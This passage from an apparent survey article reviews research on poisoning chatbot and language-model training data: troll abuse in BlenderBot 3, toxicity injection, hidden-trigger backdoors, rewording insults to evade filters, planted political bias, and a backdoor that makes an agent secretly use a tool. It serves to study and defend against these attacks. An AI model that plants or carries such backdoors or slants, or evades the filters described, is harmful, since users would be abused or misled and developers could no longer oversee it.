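Ju and colleagues tested this on 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. They were again better at finding poor messages when they considered the same user's other messages instead of judging each message alone. However, they used an existing safety classifier that these users had had no chance to mislead. The result supports judging data by its author when the classifier comes from a trustworthy source, but it doesn't solve the problem of trolls who have helped to train the classifier.

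### From the classifier to the chatbot's replies

SafetyMix measures damage to a safety classifier, not to the chatbot's replies, so an error rate of 31% doesn't mean that a chatbot would give toxic replies to 31% of its inputs. The classifier's mistakes could harm the chatbot indirectly, by letting abuse into its training data or failing to block a toxic reply. But if the chatbot learns by imitating users, a troll doesn't need to mislabel anything, because training on his insults makes the chatbot more likely to produce them. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that trolls might exploit this kind of learning differently, and they did not examine whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of retraining.

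Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022 in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, their paper on Meta's next version, BlenderBot 3x. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that threshold. Paid workers judged 10.3% of the human messages they checked to be inappropriate, close to the 13% in the earlier sample. The figure was 23.0% in the adversarial conversations and 4.8% in the others, so discarding the adversarial conversations would not have removed all the abuse.

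Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 on all the human messages, much as the self-feeding chatbot and the game had done. A model that predicts people's judgements rated 83.3% of the chatbot's replies as good before this training and only 79.0% afterwards. These ratings measure general quality, not toxicity, and trolls were probably not the only cause of the drop. People also talk to a chatbot differently from how they want it to talk to them. If users mostly give orders, a chatbot that imitates them will learn to give orders too.

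BlenderBot 3's own replies were much better training material than the self-feeding chatbot's had been in 2019, provided that the good ones were separated from the bad. Training BlenderBot 3 to imitate replies that the judging model rated as good, and to avoid those it rated as bad, raised the share of good replies to 90.4%. The self-feeding chatbot had got worse when it learned from its own replies. BlenderBot 3's replies were better to begin with, and its training also used the bad ones as examples to avoid.

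The judging model was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Xu and colleagues tried removing unreliable users' ratings with a method from Ju and colleagues. This raised the model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Replacing the users' 94,428 ratings with 22,928 judgements from paid workers raised it much further, to 88.8%.

They also used the abusive conversations as training data, replacing BlenderBot 3's unsafe replies with a polite suggestion to change the subject. When they always used the same sentence, the chatbot learned to change the subject far too often, so the share of good replies fell to 39.7%. They then varied the sentence, mentioned the subject of the conversation in it, and trained the chatbot not to use it in harmless conversations. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.8% to 99.6%, while the share of good replies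 stayed at 90.4%.

With this method, the troll's messages stay in the training data as context, not as replies to imitate. Trolls can influence the chatbot's replies mainly through their ratings, or by provoking bad replies that the judging model wrongly rates as good.

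## The first controlled toxicity injection experiments, 2023

In December 2023, Weeks and colleagues at Virginia Tech published the first systematic measurements of how toxic a chatbot becomes when it learns to imitate trolls. Meta's researchers had measured how trolls damage a safety classifier, but not this effect. The Virginia Tech group retrained two small chatbots on conversations, raising the share with abusive users from 1% to 40%. At 1%, the chatbots' replies to harmless messages hardly changed, but at 30%, one of them answered more than a fifth of harmless messages with abuse.

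The paper cites Tay as an earlier case of such an attack, though the public record doesn't establish this. The experiment does show that users can make a chatbot abusive this way if they supply enough of its training data.

### One side of the conversation

The attacker in these experiments is an ordinary user who controls only their own messages, whereas in most data poisoning research the attacker can write whole training examples.

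Weeks and colleagues attacked two chatbots. They made the first by fine-tuning BART, a language model with 140 million parameters, on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had already fine-tuned on polite conversations.

Bots simulated the users, because hiring people to abuse chatbots thousands of times would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Automated agents simulated the trolls. A BlenderBot with a billion parameters simulated the honest users who talked to BART. When the victim was BlenderBot, a second copy of the victim simulated the honest users, because the billion-parameter model didn't fit into the computers' memory.

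Each conversation had ten turns and began with a line from PersonaChat, a collection of polite conversations in which paid workers get to know each other. The researchers generated 24,000 conversations for each victim. They used only the users' turns as responses, with the three previous turns as context. This gave five context-response pairs per conversation, or 120,000 for each victim. They retrained each victim five times, each time on a random half of the pairs, and averaged the results.

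At a 1% injection rate, 240 of the 24,000 conversations contained abuse. The agent was abusive in every one of its turns, so those conversations held at most 1,200 poisoned pairs, about 600 in each random half. At 30%, 7,200 conversations contained abuse, with up to 36,000 poisoned pairs.

If the chatbot says it will be cold today and the agent answers with an insult, the resulting pair has a harmless context and a toxic response. The chatbot then apologises and says it may rain, and the agent insults it again. The context of this second pair includes the first insult, so the pair trains the chatbot to be abusive in a conversation that is already abusive. If the agent takes all five user turns, only the first pair has an entirely harmless context. This may be one reason poisoning affected the chatbots' replies to toxic inputs much more than their replies to clean ones.

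The higher injection rates have some basis in real user data. About a tenth of the sampled messages from BlenderBot 3's users were inappropriate. Not all of them were as bad as the abuse in this experiment, but a developer who trained on every message would have had a substantial injection rate without any organised attack.

### Where the abuse came from

The agents got their abuse from one of three sources. The simplest was a set of 1,351 abusive tweets, from which an agent picked at random regardless of the topic. The second was a toxic chatbot that Weeks and colleagues built by fine-tuning another copy of BART on 249,000 abusive Reddit exchanges. The third was GPT-J, the model Kilcher had turned into GPT-4chan, but here it had no extra training and only followed written instructions.

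Even after fine-tuning on only abusive exchanges, the toxic chatbot gave toxic replies to just 40% of clean inputs. The researchers think this is because BART had first been trained on mostly clean text. To get toxic replies more reliably, they had the chatbot generate several replies to each input and used their toxicity classifier to select the most toxic one.

The table gives the response toxicity rate, in percent, at four injection rates:

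| Victim and inputs | Source of abuse | 0% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, clean inputs | Random tweets | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| | Toxic chatbot | 0.00 | 0.12 | 3.42 | 21.98 |
| | GPT-J | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.30 | 1.96 |
| BART, toxic inputs | Random tweets | 0.64 | 13.78 | 27.94 | 38.16 |
| | Toxic chatbot | 0.64 | 9.58 | 37.80 | 60.52 |
| | GPT-J | 0.64 | 13.60 | 17.58 | 31.34 |
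| BlenderBot, clean inputs | Random tweets | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| | Toxic chatbot | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.66 | 7.60 |
| | GPT-J | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.92 |
| BlenderBot, toxic inputs | Random tweets | 0.58 | 4.62 | 24.90 | 36.94 |
| | Toxic chatbot | 0.58 | 4.64 | 24.38 | 40.06 |
| | GPT-J | 0.58 | 4.74 | 31.78 | 43.22 |

The paper reports that even 1% injection produced toxic replies to more than 10% of toxic inputs, which is true of BART with two of the three sources. BlenderBot stayed below 5% with all three, although this was still about eight times its rate without poisoning.

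On clean inputs, 1% injection had very little effect. The highest rate of toxic replies was 0.20%, or two in 1,000, which a few classifier errors could explain. With the toxic chatbot as the attacker, BART's rate rose steeply as injection increased, reaching 35.40% at 40% injection. BlenderBot's rate was levelling off by then, at 8.70%.

An honest user's chance of getting at least one toxic reply grows over a chat. If each reply is independent, someone who sends BART ten harmless messages has about a 1% chance at 1% injection, 29% at 10% and 92% at 30%.

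Toxic replies within a conversation probably aren't independent. Once the chatbot has insulted a user, the insult and the user's angry answer become part of the context for its next reply. The chatbot is then in the kind of conversation where its toxicity rate is highest. The researchers scored single replies, so their results can't show how quickly a whole chat would deteriorate. The rates for toxic inputs are also close to a worst case, because the researchers took those inputs from Reddit threads in which an abusive comment had already drawn an abusive reply.

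### Why fitting abuse taught more

At a 30% injection rate, BART gave toxic responses to 21.98% of clean inputs when the injected abuse came from the toxic chatbot, but to only 1.52% when it came from the random tweets. Weeks and colleagues suggest this is because abuse that fits the conversation is easier to learn.

This makes sense given how training works. Suppose a user mentions a new job, and the recorded reply sneers at the job. The word "job" in the context makes the word "job" in the reply easier to predict. From many such pairs, the model can learn to sneer at whatever the user has just mentioned, including holidays and pets. If the recorded reply is instead a tweet insulting a footballer, the context doesn't help predict it. The model can memorise the tweet or make insulting words a little more probable everywhere, but it has no pattern to apply to other conversations.

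Repetition may also have made the tweets less effective at higher injection rates. At 1% injection, the agents needed at most 1,200 insults, which the 1,351 tweets could cover with little or no repetition. At 30%, they needed up to 36,000, so each tweet appeared up to about 27 times on average. On BART's toxic inputs, the tweets did better than the toxic chatbot at 1% injection (13.78% against 9.58%) but fell behind as the rate rose, as one would expect if BART was learning the same few sentences repeatedly.

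Part of the difference could come from the scoring. The researchers used the same classifier to select the toxic chatbot's training data, choose its worst replies and score the victims. A victim that imitated those replies would produce insults the classifier recognises well. People had labelled the tweets, so a victim that imitated the tweets' style might have produced more insults that the classifier missed. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of context.

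Abuse that fit the conversation wasn't always the most effective, either. GPT-J also took the conversation into account, yet at 10% and 30% injection its abuse had the least effect on BART's replies to toxic inputs. It had the most effect on BlenderBot's replies to toxic inputs. The toxic chatbot and the BART victim started from the same language model, which may have made the chatbot's sentences especially easy for the victim to learn.

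The classifier's errors also mean that the true rate may differ from the measured 21.98%. If its precision and recall were the same as on Wikipedia comments, the true rate would be about 32%. But the classifier recognised 96.67% of the abuse in BART's poisoned training data. If BART's own insults resembled that abuse, the classifier missed very few of them, and the true rate was close to 22%.

### Planting a trigger from one side

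In a second set of experiments, the agents tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a single word. Someone who controls a whole dataset can write the trigger into any context. A user can do something similar because their earlier messages become part of the context. The agent used the trigger in a harmless message, let the chatbot answer, and then sent an abusive message. It did this twice in each poisoned conversation, so two of the five pairs connected the trigger with abuse.

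Weeks and colleagues used two versions of their toxic chatbot. One was the version from the first experiment, whose abuse was varied. They had trained the other on only 30,000 exchanges, and it repeated itself more. The table shows how often the victims gave a toxic reply to a harmless input that contained the trigger:

| Victim | Abuse | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Varied | 0.10% | 48.80% | 74.82% | 89.62% |
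| BART | Repetitive | 0.38% | 68.34% | 81.56% | 97.02% |
| BlenderBot | Varied | 0.34% | 8.06% | 6.48% | 2.18% |
| BlenderBot | Repetitive | 7.44% | 28.40% | 70.58% | 99.50% |

For BART, the backdoor almost never worked at 1% injection and worked about half the time at 5%. BlenderBot averaged 7.44% at 1% injection, but the standard deviation across runs was 11.11 percentage points, so the backdoor apparently worked in some runs and not in others.

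BlenderBot resisted varied abuse well. Its rate of toxic responses even fell as the injection rate rose from 5% to 30%, which the paper doesn't explain. But it failed almost completely against repetitive abuse at 30% injection. This is probably because each repetition makes the same few insults more likely after the trigger word, and a chatbot can learn that association without becoming abusive in general.

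The researchers point out that repetitive abuse is easier to find by searching the data for duplicates, but they didn't test such a search. The repetitive chatbot's insults tended to share stretches of wording rather than repeat a single sentence thousands of times, so a developer would have to decide how much overlap is suspicious in a dataset where honest users also repeat themselves.

Without a search like that, the backdoor would be hard to notice. The BlenderBot that responded to the trigger with abuse 99.50% of the time gave toxic replies to only 0.58% of harmless messages without the trigger. Its automatic scores for coherence and language quality were almost the same as without an attack. BART's backdoor would be easier to notice, because after training on varied abuse at a 30% injection rate, the model also gave toxic replies to 3.28% of harmless messages without the trigger.

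According to Weeks and colleagues, backdoors are harder to plant in chatbots than in text classifiers, where earlier researchers had achieved over 99% success at a 10% injection rate. The comparison is a little unfair because a classifier with a backdoor only has to switch one label, while a chatbot has to compose an abusive sentence. Also, only two of the five pairs in a poisoned conversation were abusive, so poisoning 10% of conversations made only 4% of pairs abusive.

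The paper also warns that an attacker could choose a trigger related to politics or a minority, so that the chatbot would bully people who brought up the subject. The experiment doesn't test this, because its triggers were words that rarely occur in PersonaChat. Honest users would often mention a common subject, and their conversations would teach the chatbot to reply politely to it, so such a backdoor would probably need more poisoned conversations.

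### Filters against a careless attacker

The researchers tested several defences at 30% injection, with abuse from the toxic chatbot. All of them depended on a toxicity classifier.

A training filter removes the pairs that a classifier flags as toxic before the chatbot trains on them. The researchers tried this with their own classifier and with Google's Perspective API. They also tried a two-stage filter that used their own classifier before training and again at reply time. The chatbot composed 20 candidate replies, and the program discarded any that the classifier flagged. If it flagged all 20, the user got the least toxic one. In the last defence, the developer keeps all the pairs but labels each one as toxic or clean. The chatbot learns what the labels mean, and the program then always requests a clean reply.

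The next table gives the rates of toxic responses to toxic inputs. "Reworded" means the attacker disguised the abuse to get it past a classifier.

| Defence | BART, plain abuse | BART, reworded | BlenderBot, plain abuse | BlenderBot, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 40.06% | 33.78% |
| Training filter, own classifier | 5.86% | 36.72% | 2.22% | 15.84% |
| Training filter, Perspective | 10.86% | 31.00% | 10.80% | 13.14% |
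| Two-stage filter | 5.42% | 18.24% | 1.02% | 13.68% |
| Labels | 6.62% | 33.52% | 2.06% | 16.44% |

Every defence helped a great deal against plain abuse. The two-stage filter cut BART's rate of toxic replies to clean inputs from 21.98% to zero. But BART still gave toxic replies to 5.42% of toxic inputs, even though the training filter had removed nearly all the abuse.

The poisoned pairs that the filter misses can explain this. At 30% injection, up to 300 of every 1,000 pairs are poisoned. A filter with a recall of 96.67% misses ten of them, which remain among 700 clean pairs and make up 1.4% of the training data. Without any defence, 1% injection gave BART a toxicity rate of 9.58% on toxic inputs, so a rate of 5% or 6% after filtering is about what one would expect.

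Filters did even better against backdoors, for the same reason. BART's backdoor had hardly worked at 1% injection, so a filter only had to reduce the injection rate to about 1%. With the researchers' classifier as the training filter, BART's response rate to the trigger fell from 89.62% to 0.02%.

These results overstate how well the filter works, because it used the classifier that had helped to create the abuse. Filtering with Perspective is a more independent test, and it left both chatbots giving toxic replies to nearly 11% of toxic inputs. At its recommended threshold of 0.9, Perspective found only 17.3% of the abuse, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. Developers who rely on this service will soon need another one, since Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day.

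To test a filter that didn't match the attacker's abuse, Weeks and colleagues trained a classifier on insults but not on threats or other kinds of toxic text. Its recall fell to 70.05% on the abuse sent to BART and 59.76% on the abuse sent to BlenderBot. They didn't retrain the chatbots on what this filter let through. For BART, it would leave about 90 poisoned pairs among 700 clean ones, or 11% of the data. An undefended BART at 10% injection gave toxic replies to 37.80% of toxic inputs, so a BART trained on the filtered data could still be very abusive.

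### Filters against an attacker who rewords

Next, the researchers imagined an attacker who knows that the developer uses a filter but can't see it or test messages on it. They used existing software to reword each insult so that a publicly available classifier would label it harmless, while preserving as much of the meaning as possible.

With no defence, rewording the abuse lowered BART's toxic response rate on toxic inputs only from 60.52% to 56.80%. With the training filter, rewording raised the rate from 5.86% to 36.72% on toxic inputs and from zero to 8.00% on clean inputs. Abuse disguised to evade one classifier therefore also evaded another that the attacker had never seen.

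The two-stage filter worked best for BART, which still gave toxic replies to 18.24% of toxic inputs and 1.70% of clean ones. Checking the replies had added almost nothing against plain abuse, but against reworded abuse it halved the rate left by the training filter. This was apparently because BART often put the abuse in more recognisable words, though a chatbot that had learned disguised insults might have produced equally well-disguised ones. These figures are a good argument for checking the replies as well as cleaning the training data.

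For BlenderBot, Perspective did slightly better than the two-stage filter. Perspective also beat the researchers' own classifier as a training filter for both victim chatbots when the attacker reworded the abuse. This again suggests that their classifier did well against plain abuse partly because they had also used it to help select that abuse.

Rewording the insults helped some backdoors survive filtering, but not others. After BART was poisoned with varied abuse, its rate of toxic responses to the trigger was 46.56% with the training filter and 13.38% with the two-stage filter. BlenderBot's backdoor depended on repetitive abuse, and its rate fell to 2.78% with the training filter alone. Only 16.5% of the reworded insults sent to BlenderBot had got past the developer's classifier, and the paper suggests that better rewording software would raise this figure.

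Cheruvu and colleagues, from the same group, later reran the rewording attack on BART with the original code and data. On toxic inputs, the rate of toxic responses was 54.78% without a defence, 18.08% with the two-stage filter, and below 1% with their own newer defence. On clean inputs without a defence, it was 13.76%, compared with 18.74% in the first study. The main result is therefore repeatable, though nobody outside the group appears to have confirmed it.

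All these defences judge each pair separately, so they don't use the rest of the conversation as evidence. An agent that is abusive in all five of its turns gives the classifier five chances to detect it. If the classifier detects only half of the reworded insults, independently of each other, the chance that it misses all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A developer who discarded every conversation with a flag in it would then remove about 97% of the poisoned ones, along with some honest conversations. The attacker could respond by being abusive only once per conversation, but he would need five times as many conversations to plant the same number of insults.

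### Did polite training data protect BlenderBot?

With the toxic chatbot as the attacker, BlenderBot ended up much less toxic than BART. Weeks and colleagues suspect this is because Facebook had fine-tuned BlenderBot on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and an engaging personality. In the slides for their conference talk, they conclude more confidently that safety alignment can make chatbots resilient to such attacks.

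Fine-tuning on polite conversations makes an unpoisoned BlenderBot less toxic. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* had tested a 90-million-parameter version before and after this fine-tuning. The share of replies that a classifier flagged as unsafe fell from 17.8% to 9.5% on Reddit threads, and from 12.1% to 1.6% on polite conversations.

A chatbot with a low toxicity rate isn't necessarily hard to corrupt. After retraining on clean conversations only, BART and BlenderBot had toxicity rates of 0.64% and 0.58% on toxic inputs. At 30% injection, their rates were 20 percentage points apart, a gap that their starting rates can't explain.

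To find out whether it was the fine-tuning data, the researchers would have had to poison a BlenderBot that lacked this fine-tuning and compare the two. Instead, they compared chatbots that also differed in several other ways:

- BlenderBot was almost three times as large as BART.
- The researchers adjusted BART's weights after every eight pairs and BlenderBot's after every 128. In the same six passes through the data, BART had about 45,000 small adjustments and BlenderBot about 2,800 larger ones.
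- BlenderBot's honest users were copies of itself. Most of its new training data was therefore text that it might have written anyway, which would tend to reinforce its existing habits.
- The clean test inputs came from PersonaChat, and one of the datasets in BlenderBot's polite fine-tuning was based on PersonaChat. It had already practised friendly replies to this sort of message.

The last difference could help explain why BlenderBot's advantage was so large on clean inputs. On toxic inputs, its advantage depended on the attacker. With GPT-J as the attacker and 30% injection, BlenderBot gave toxic responses to 43.22% of toxic inputs, compared with 31.34% for BART.

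*Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (2021) gives a less favourable explanation for BlenderBot's good behaviour. It observes that the chatbot's fine-tuning data makes it change the subject and ask simple questions, such as whether the user has a pet. This makes it hard to draw into an argument, whether or not it has learned anything about abuse.

BlenderBot's resistance also seems to depend on the kind of poisoned data. When Cheruvu and colleagues poisoned it with subtler examples, such as biased opinions and agreement with toxic remarks, it gave bad replies to 69.9% of toxic inputs, not far below BART's 79.8%. This is plausible if BlenderBot had mainly learned a friendly tone, because a reply can agree with a bigoted remark and still sound friendly.

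### Simulated users and missing checks

The bots that played honest users never swore at the chatbot, lost patience or typed nonsense, as real users sometimes do. Real conversations would contain some abuse even at 0% injection and would be more varied, which could make the attacker's pairs stand out less or have less influence. Weeks and colleagues say they don't know how using simulated conversations affected the attacks.

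They also retrained each chatbot only once, on new conversations alone. If a developer mixed in an equal amount of older, clean data, a 30% injection rate would fall to 15%. But dialog-based learning repeats the retraining, so if insulted users answered with insults, the abuse could grow with each round, as it could with Cleverbot. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger over several rounds.

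Both chatbots attacked were small even for 2023. The researchers couldn't retrain ChatGPT or GPT-3, whose weights were not public, and they lacked the computing power to retrain the larger BlenderBots. They tried DialoGPT, but it produced nonsense after retraining. The percentages therefore apply to two chatbots without modern safety training, and there's no simple way to convert them into rates for a current assistant. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) finds that ordinary chat can also poison language models that update their weights during a session, so the general danger extends beyond small chatbots and retraining in batches.

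The paper's most important omission is probably the users' accounts. The developer in its experiments never looks for fake users or considers a person's other messages, whereas Meta's researchers had done so. An attacker would have had to add about 2,300 conversations to the BlenderBot 3 data that Meta analysed to make up 1% of it, and about 98,000 to make up 30%. Automated agents could produce that many, but they would have to spread them over many accounts to avoid looking suspicious. Limiting how many conversations each account could contribute would make the attack much harder, even if the developer's classifier missed half of the abuse.

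## Hidden triggers and planted opinions, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who publishes a dataset, or who is paid to write sample answers for a developer, writes both sides of the conversation, unlike the trolls in the Virginia Tech experiments. The attacker can therefore poison a single subject or trigger, leave the rest of the data clean, and use much less text. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers planted political opinions, spam and gibberish this way, sometimes with fewer than 100 examples.

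### Slanted replies about one subject

Developers teach a language model to follow requests by fine-tuning it on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. Alexander Wan and colleagues poisoned this kind of data in 2023. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 100 poisoned examples made a model called T5 treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. If the phrase was somebody's name, the model could misjudge a friendly text as hostile because it mentioned that person, though this is different from writing a biased reply.

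Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a chatbot to write the biased replies. They had ChatGPT produce a variety of requests about Joe Biden, for example to analyse his health care plan. They then gave each request to another OpenAI model, along with an instruction to be subtly more negative about him. They kept only the request and the slanted answer as a training example. A model fine-tuned on such examples learns to answer as if it had received the instruction.

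They swapped these examples for some of the 52,000 used to train Alpaca, a research chatbot based on a version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion parameters. Then they sent it 200 new requests about Biden, and ChatGPT judged the tone of the replies:

| Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Negative replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

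The first 26 examples had by far the largest effect, and the last 468 added only 4.5 percentage points. Alpaca had almost nothing left to learn from the later examples, because even the OpenAI model that wrote the slanted answers was negative only 44% of the time when it could see the extra instruction. Some requests, such as asking whom Biden served under as vice president, leave little room for an opinion.

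As with the insults in the Virginia Tech experiments, it mattered whether the reply fitted the request. When Yan and colleagues applied the same extra instruction to random requests, mostly unrelated to Biden, the trained model was negative about him only 10.5% of the time.

With 520 examples, negative replies rose from 6% to 72% when the subject was OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% when it was abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model's opinion is harder to change when its original training text contained a lot about the subject. Their method could also make replies more favourable. Positive replies about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73%, while those about Biden rose only from 82.5% to 93% because most were already positive.

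Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran over 1,000 evaluations of attacks by a dishonest developer, who can poison as much of the data as he likes. They found that such attacks could plant negative opinions but were less effective at planting positive ones. On abortion, however, the positive attack changed more replies than the negative one. Which attack works better may depend on how favourable the model's replies were to begin with.

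Users who never asked Alpaca about Biden would not have noticed the poisoning. On general requests, GPT-4 scored the poisoned model's replies at 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the clean model. On requests about Biden, the score fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to recognise without consulting other sources. Political slant may also spread beyond the training examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which this happened after a model was trained on 100 to 500 left- or right-leaning answers.

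The most successful defence was to have ChatGPT grade every training example and discard those with low grades. A slanted answer looks poor because it follows an instruction that is no longer in the request. Filtering removed most of the poisoned examples in most tests. It worked well against the negative opinions about Biden and OpenAI, but less well when the subject was abortion. An attacker who wrote better answers could probably get more of them past the grader.

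Reminding the model after training to avoid bias had almost no effect on Alpaca. It worked better on a poisoned GPT-3.5, where it reduced negative replies about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the clean model's 0.5%.

### Triggers spread over several turns

If an attacker has planted an opinion about Biden in a chatbot, any user who mentions him can trigger it. Attackers can also use less noticeable triggers. In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models* (2024), Chen, Ivanov and colleagues built triggers from interjections and punctuation common in online chat, repeated over several turns.

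They poisoned 2% of a collection of 13,118 everyday conversations, or about 262. In each of these, they added the trigger to every second message and replaced the last reply with an invitation to visit a website. For comparison, they also tried putting the trigger in one message only. They then fine-tuned DialoGPT on the data:

| Kind of trigger | Success with one turn | Success with several turns |
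|---|---|---|
| Interjections | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Punctuation | 83.0% | 99.0% |

Repetition helped most with punctuation triggers, probably because punctuation is so common. If one in ten ordinary messages contains a certain mark, the clean conversations include many examples of the mark followed by a normal reply, which weakens its link with the planted reply. But if messages are independent, only one in 10,000 runs of four messages has the mark in all four. When the trigger requires the whole run, clean conversations therefore almost never show it followed by a normal reply.

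The attack also worked on small versions of GPT-Neo, OPT and LLaMA, with a success rate of at least 96% on all four chatbots. But Chen and colleagues counted a test conversation as a success if any of the chatbot's replies contained the planted sentence. If each reply had a 50% chance of containing it, a conversation with five replies would count as a success 97% of the time.

The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study has much more control than a user who plants a trigger only by talking to the chatbot. The attacker writes both speakers' lines, decides how many turns contain the trigger, and gives every poisoned conversation the same ending, but does not control the training.

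He also had an easier task than the Virginia Tech agents, because a model learns one fixed sentence more easily than it learns to compose insults. Chen and colleagues got success rates of nearly 100% with two other sentences, which praised a make of car and a conference. They didn't plant an insult, though a fixed insult should be no harder to learn.

Existing tools for finding trigger words identified the trigger less than 6% of the time, even when half of the test conversations were poisoned. A search for duplicates, which the Virginia Tech researchers had suggested for repetitive abuse, would be more promising because about 262 conversations in the training data ended with the same sentence.

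### 250 documents in a growing dataset

Yan and colleagues' 52 examples were 0.1% of Alpaca's data. Because the dataset always had 52,000 examples, their experiment can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. In a dataset ten times as large, the attacker would need 520 examples if the share matters, but still only 52 if the number does.

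Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, varied the size of the dataset used in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns language from a very large body of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the smaller models on datasets of other sizes. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

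Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could detect it during pretraining, before the model had learned to answer requests.

The researchers measured how garbled the text was by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text has a perplexity of 4. The text was noticeably garbled when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

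The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The next table works out their share of the data for each model, and the number of documents of the same length that would make up 0.1%, a share used in earlier research:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
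| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, they would have to get about 155,000 documents into the largest model's data. One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them in minutes. The attacker would still have to get developers to collect them.

The number is probably fixed because the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents. Adding clean data provides no examples of normal text after the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean data.

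Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that gibberish is a very simple behaviour and that the largest of these models was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour in a commercial model. The same caution applies to toxicity, because a model can produce gibberish while ignoring the conversation, but a planted prejudice has to appear in sentences that make sense.

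### What the fine-tuning tests add

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, this time to undo part of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For every poisoned example, they added one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the size of the dataset, which ranged from about 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

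They fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, β is the number of poisoned examples, and *n* is the total number of examples. The formula gives these success rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

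A larger dataset still gives some protection against 10 poisoned examples but almost none against 50, even though their share of the data falls from 5% to 0.05%. This is why Souly and colleagues call the number of poisoned examples needed "near-constant". They warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the individual percentages are only a guide.

In similar tests on GPT-3.5, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the weights. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the number needed fell from 90 at the lowest learning rate to 20 at the highest. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't be sure how many examples to plant.

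These tests are closer to toxicity than the gibberish tests are, because the trigger makes the model comply with requests that safety training had taught it to refuse. However, the user still has to ask for something harmful, so the results don't show that 50 examples could make a chatbot insult a user who sends an ordinary greeting.

### Other behaviours, other numbers

Later experiments support the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in which a trigger made an agent, a language model that can operate other software, secretly use one of its tools. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. The amount of clean data varied only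 fourfold, so this is a much narrower test than Souly and colleagues', which covered a hundredfold range.

In the same experiments, when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to discover. Clean data therefore helps the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model. A backdoor became reliable with 15 examples on a model with 7 billion parameters and 23 on one with 1.5 billion. The difference is uncertain because the larger model had only three runs with 15 examples. Yan and colleagues found little difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters when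 they planted negative opinions, but the 520 examples they used may have been more than enough for both.

### When the share matters

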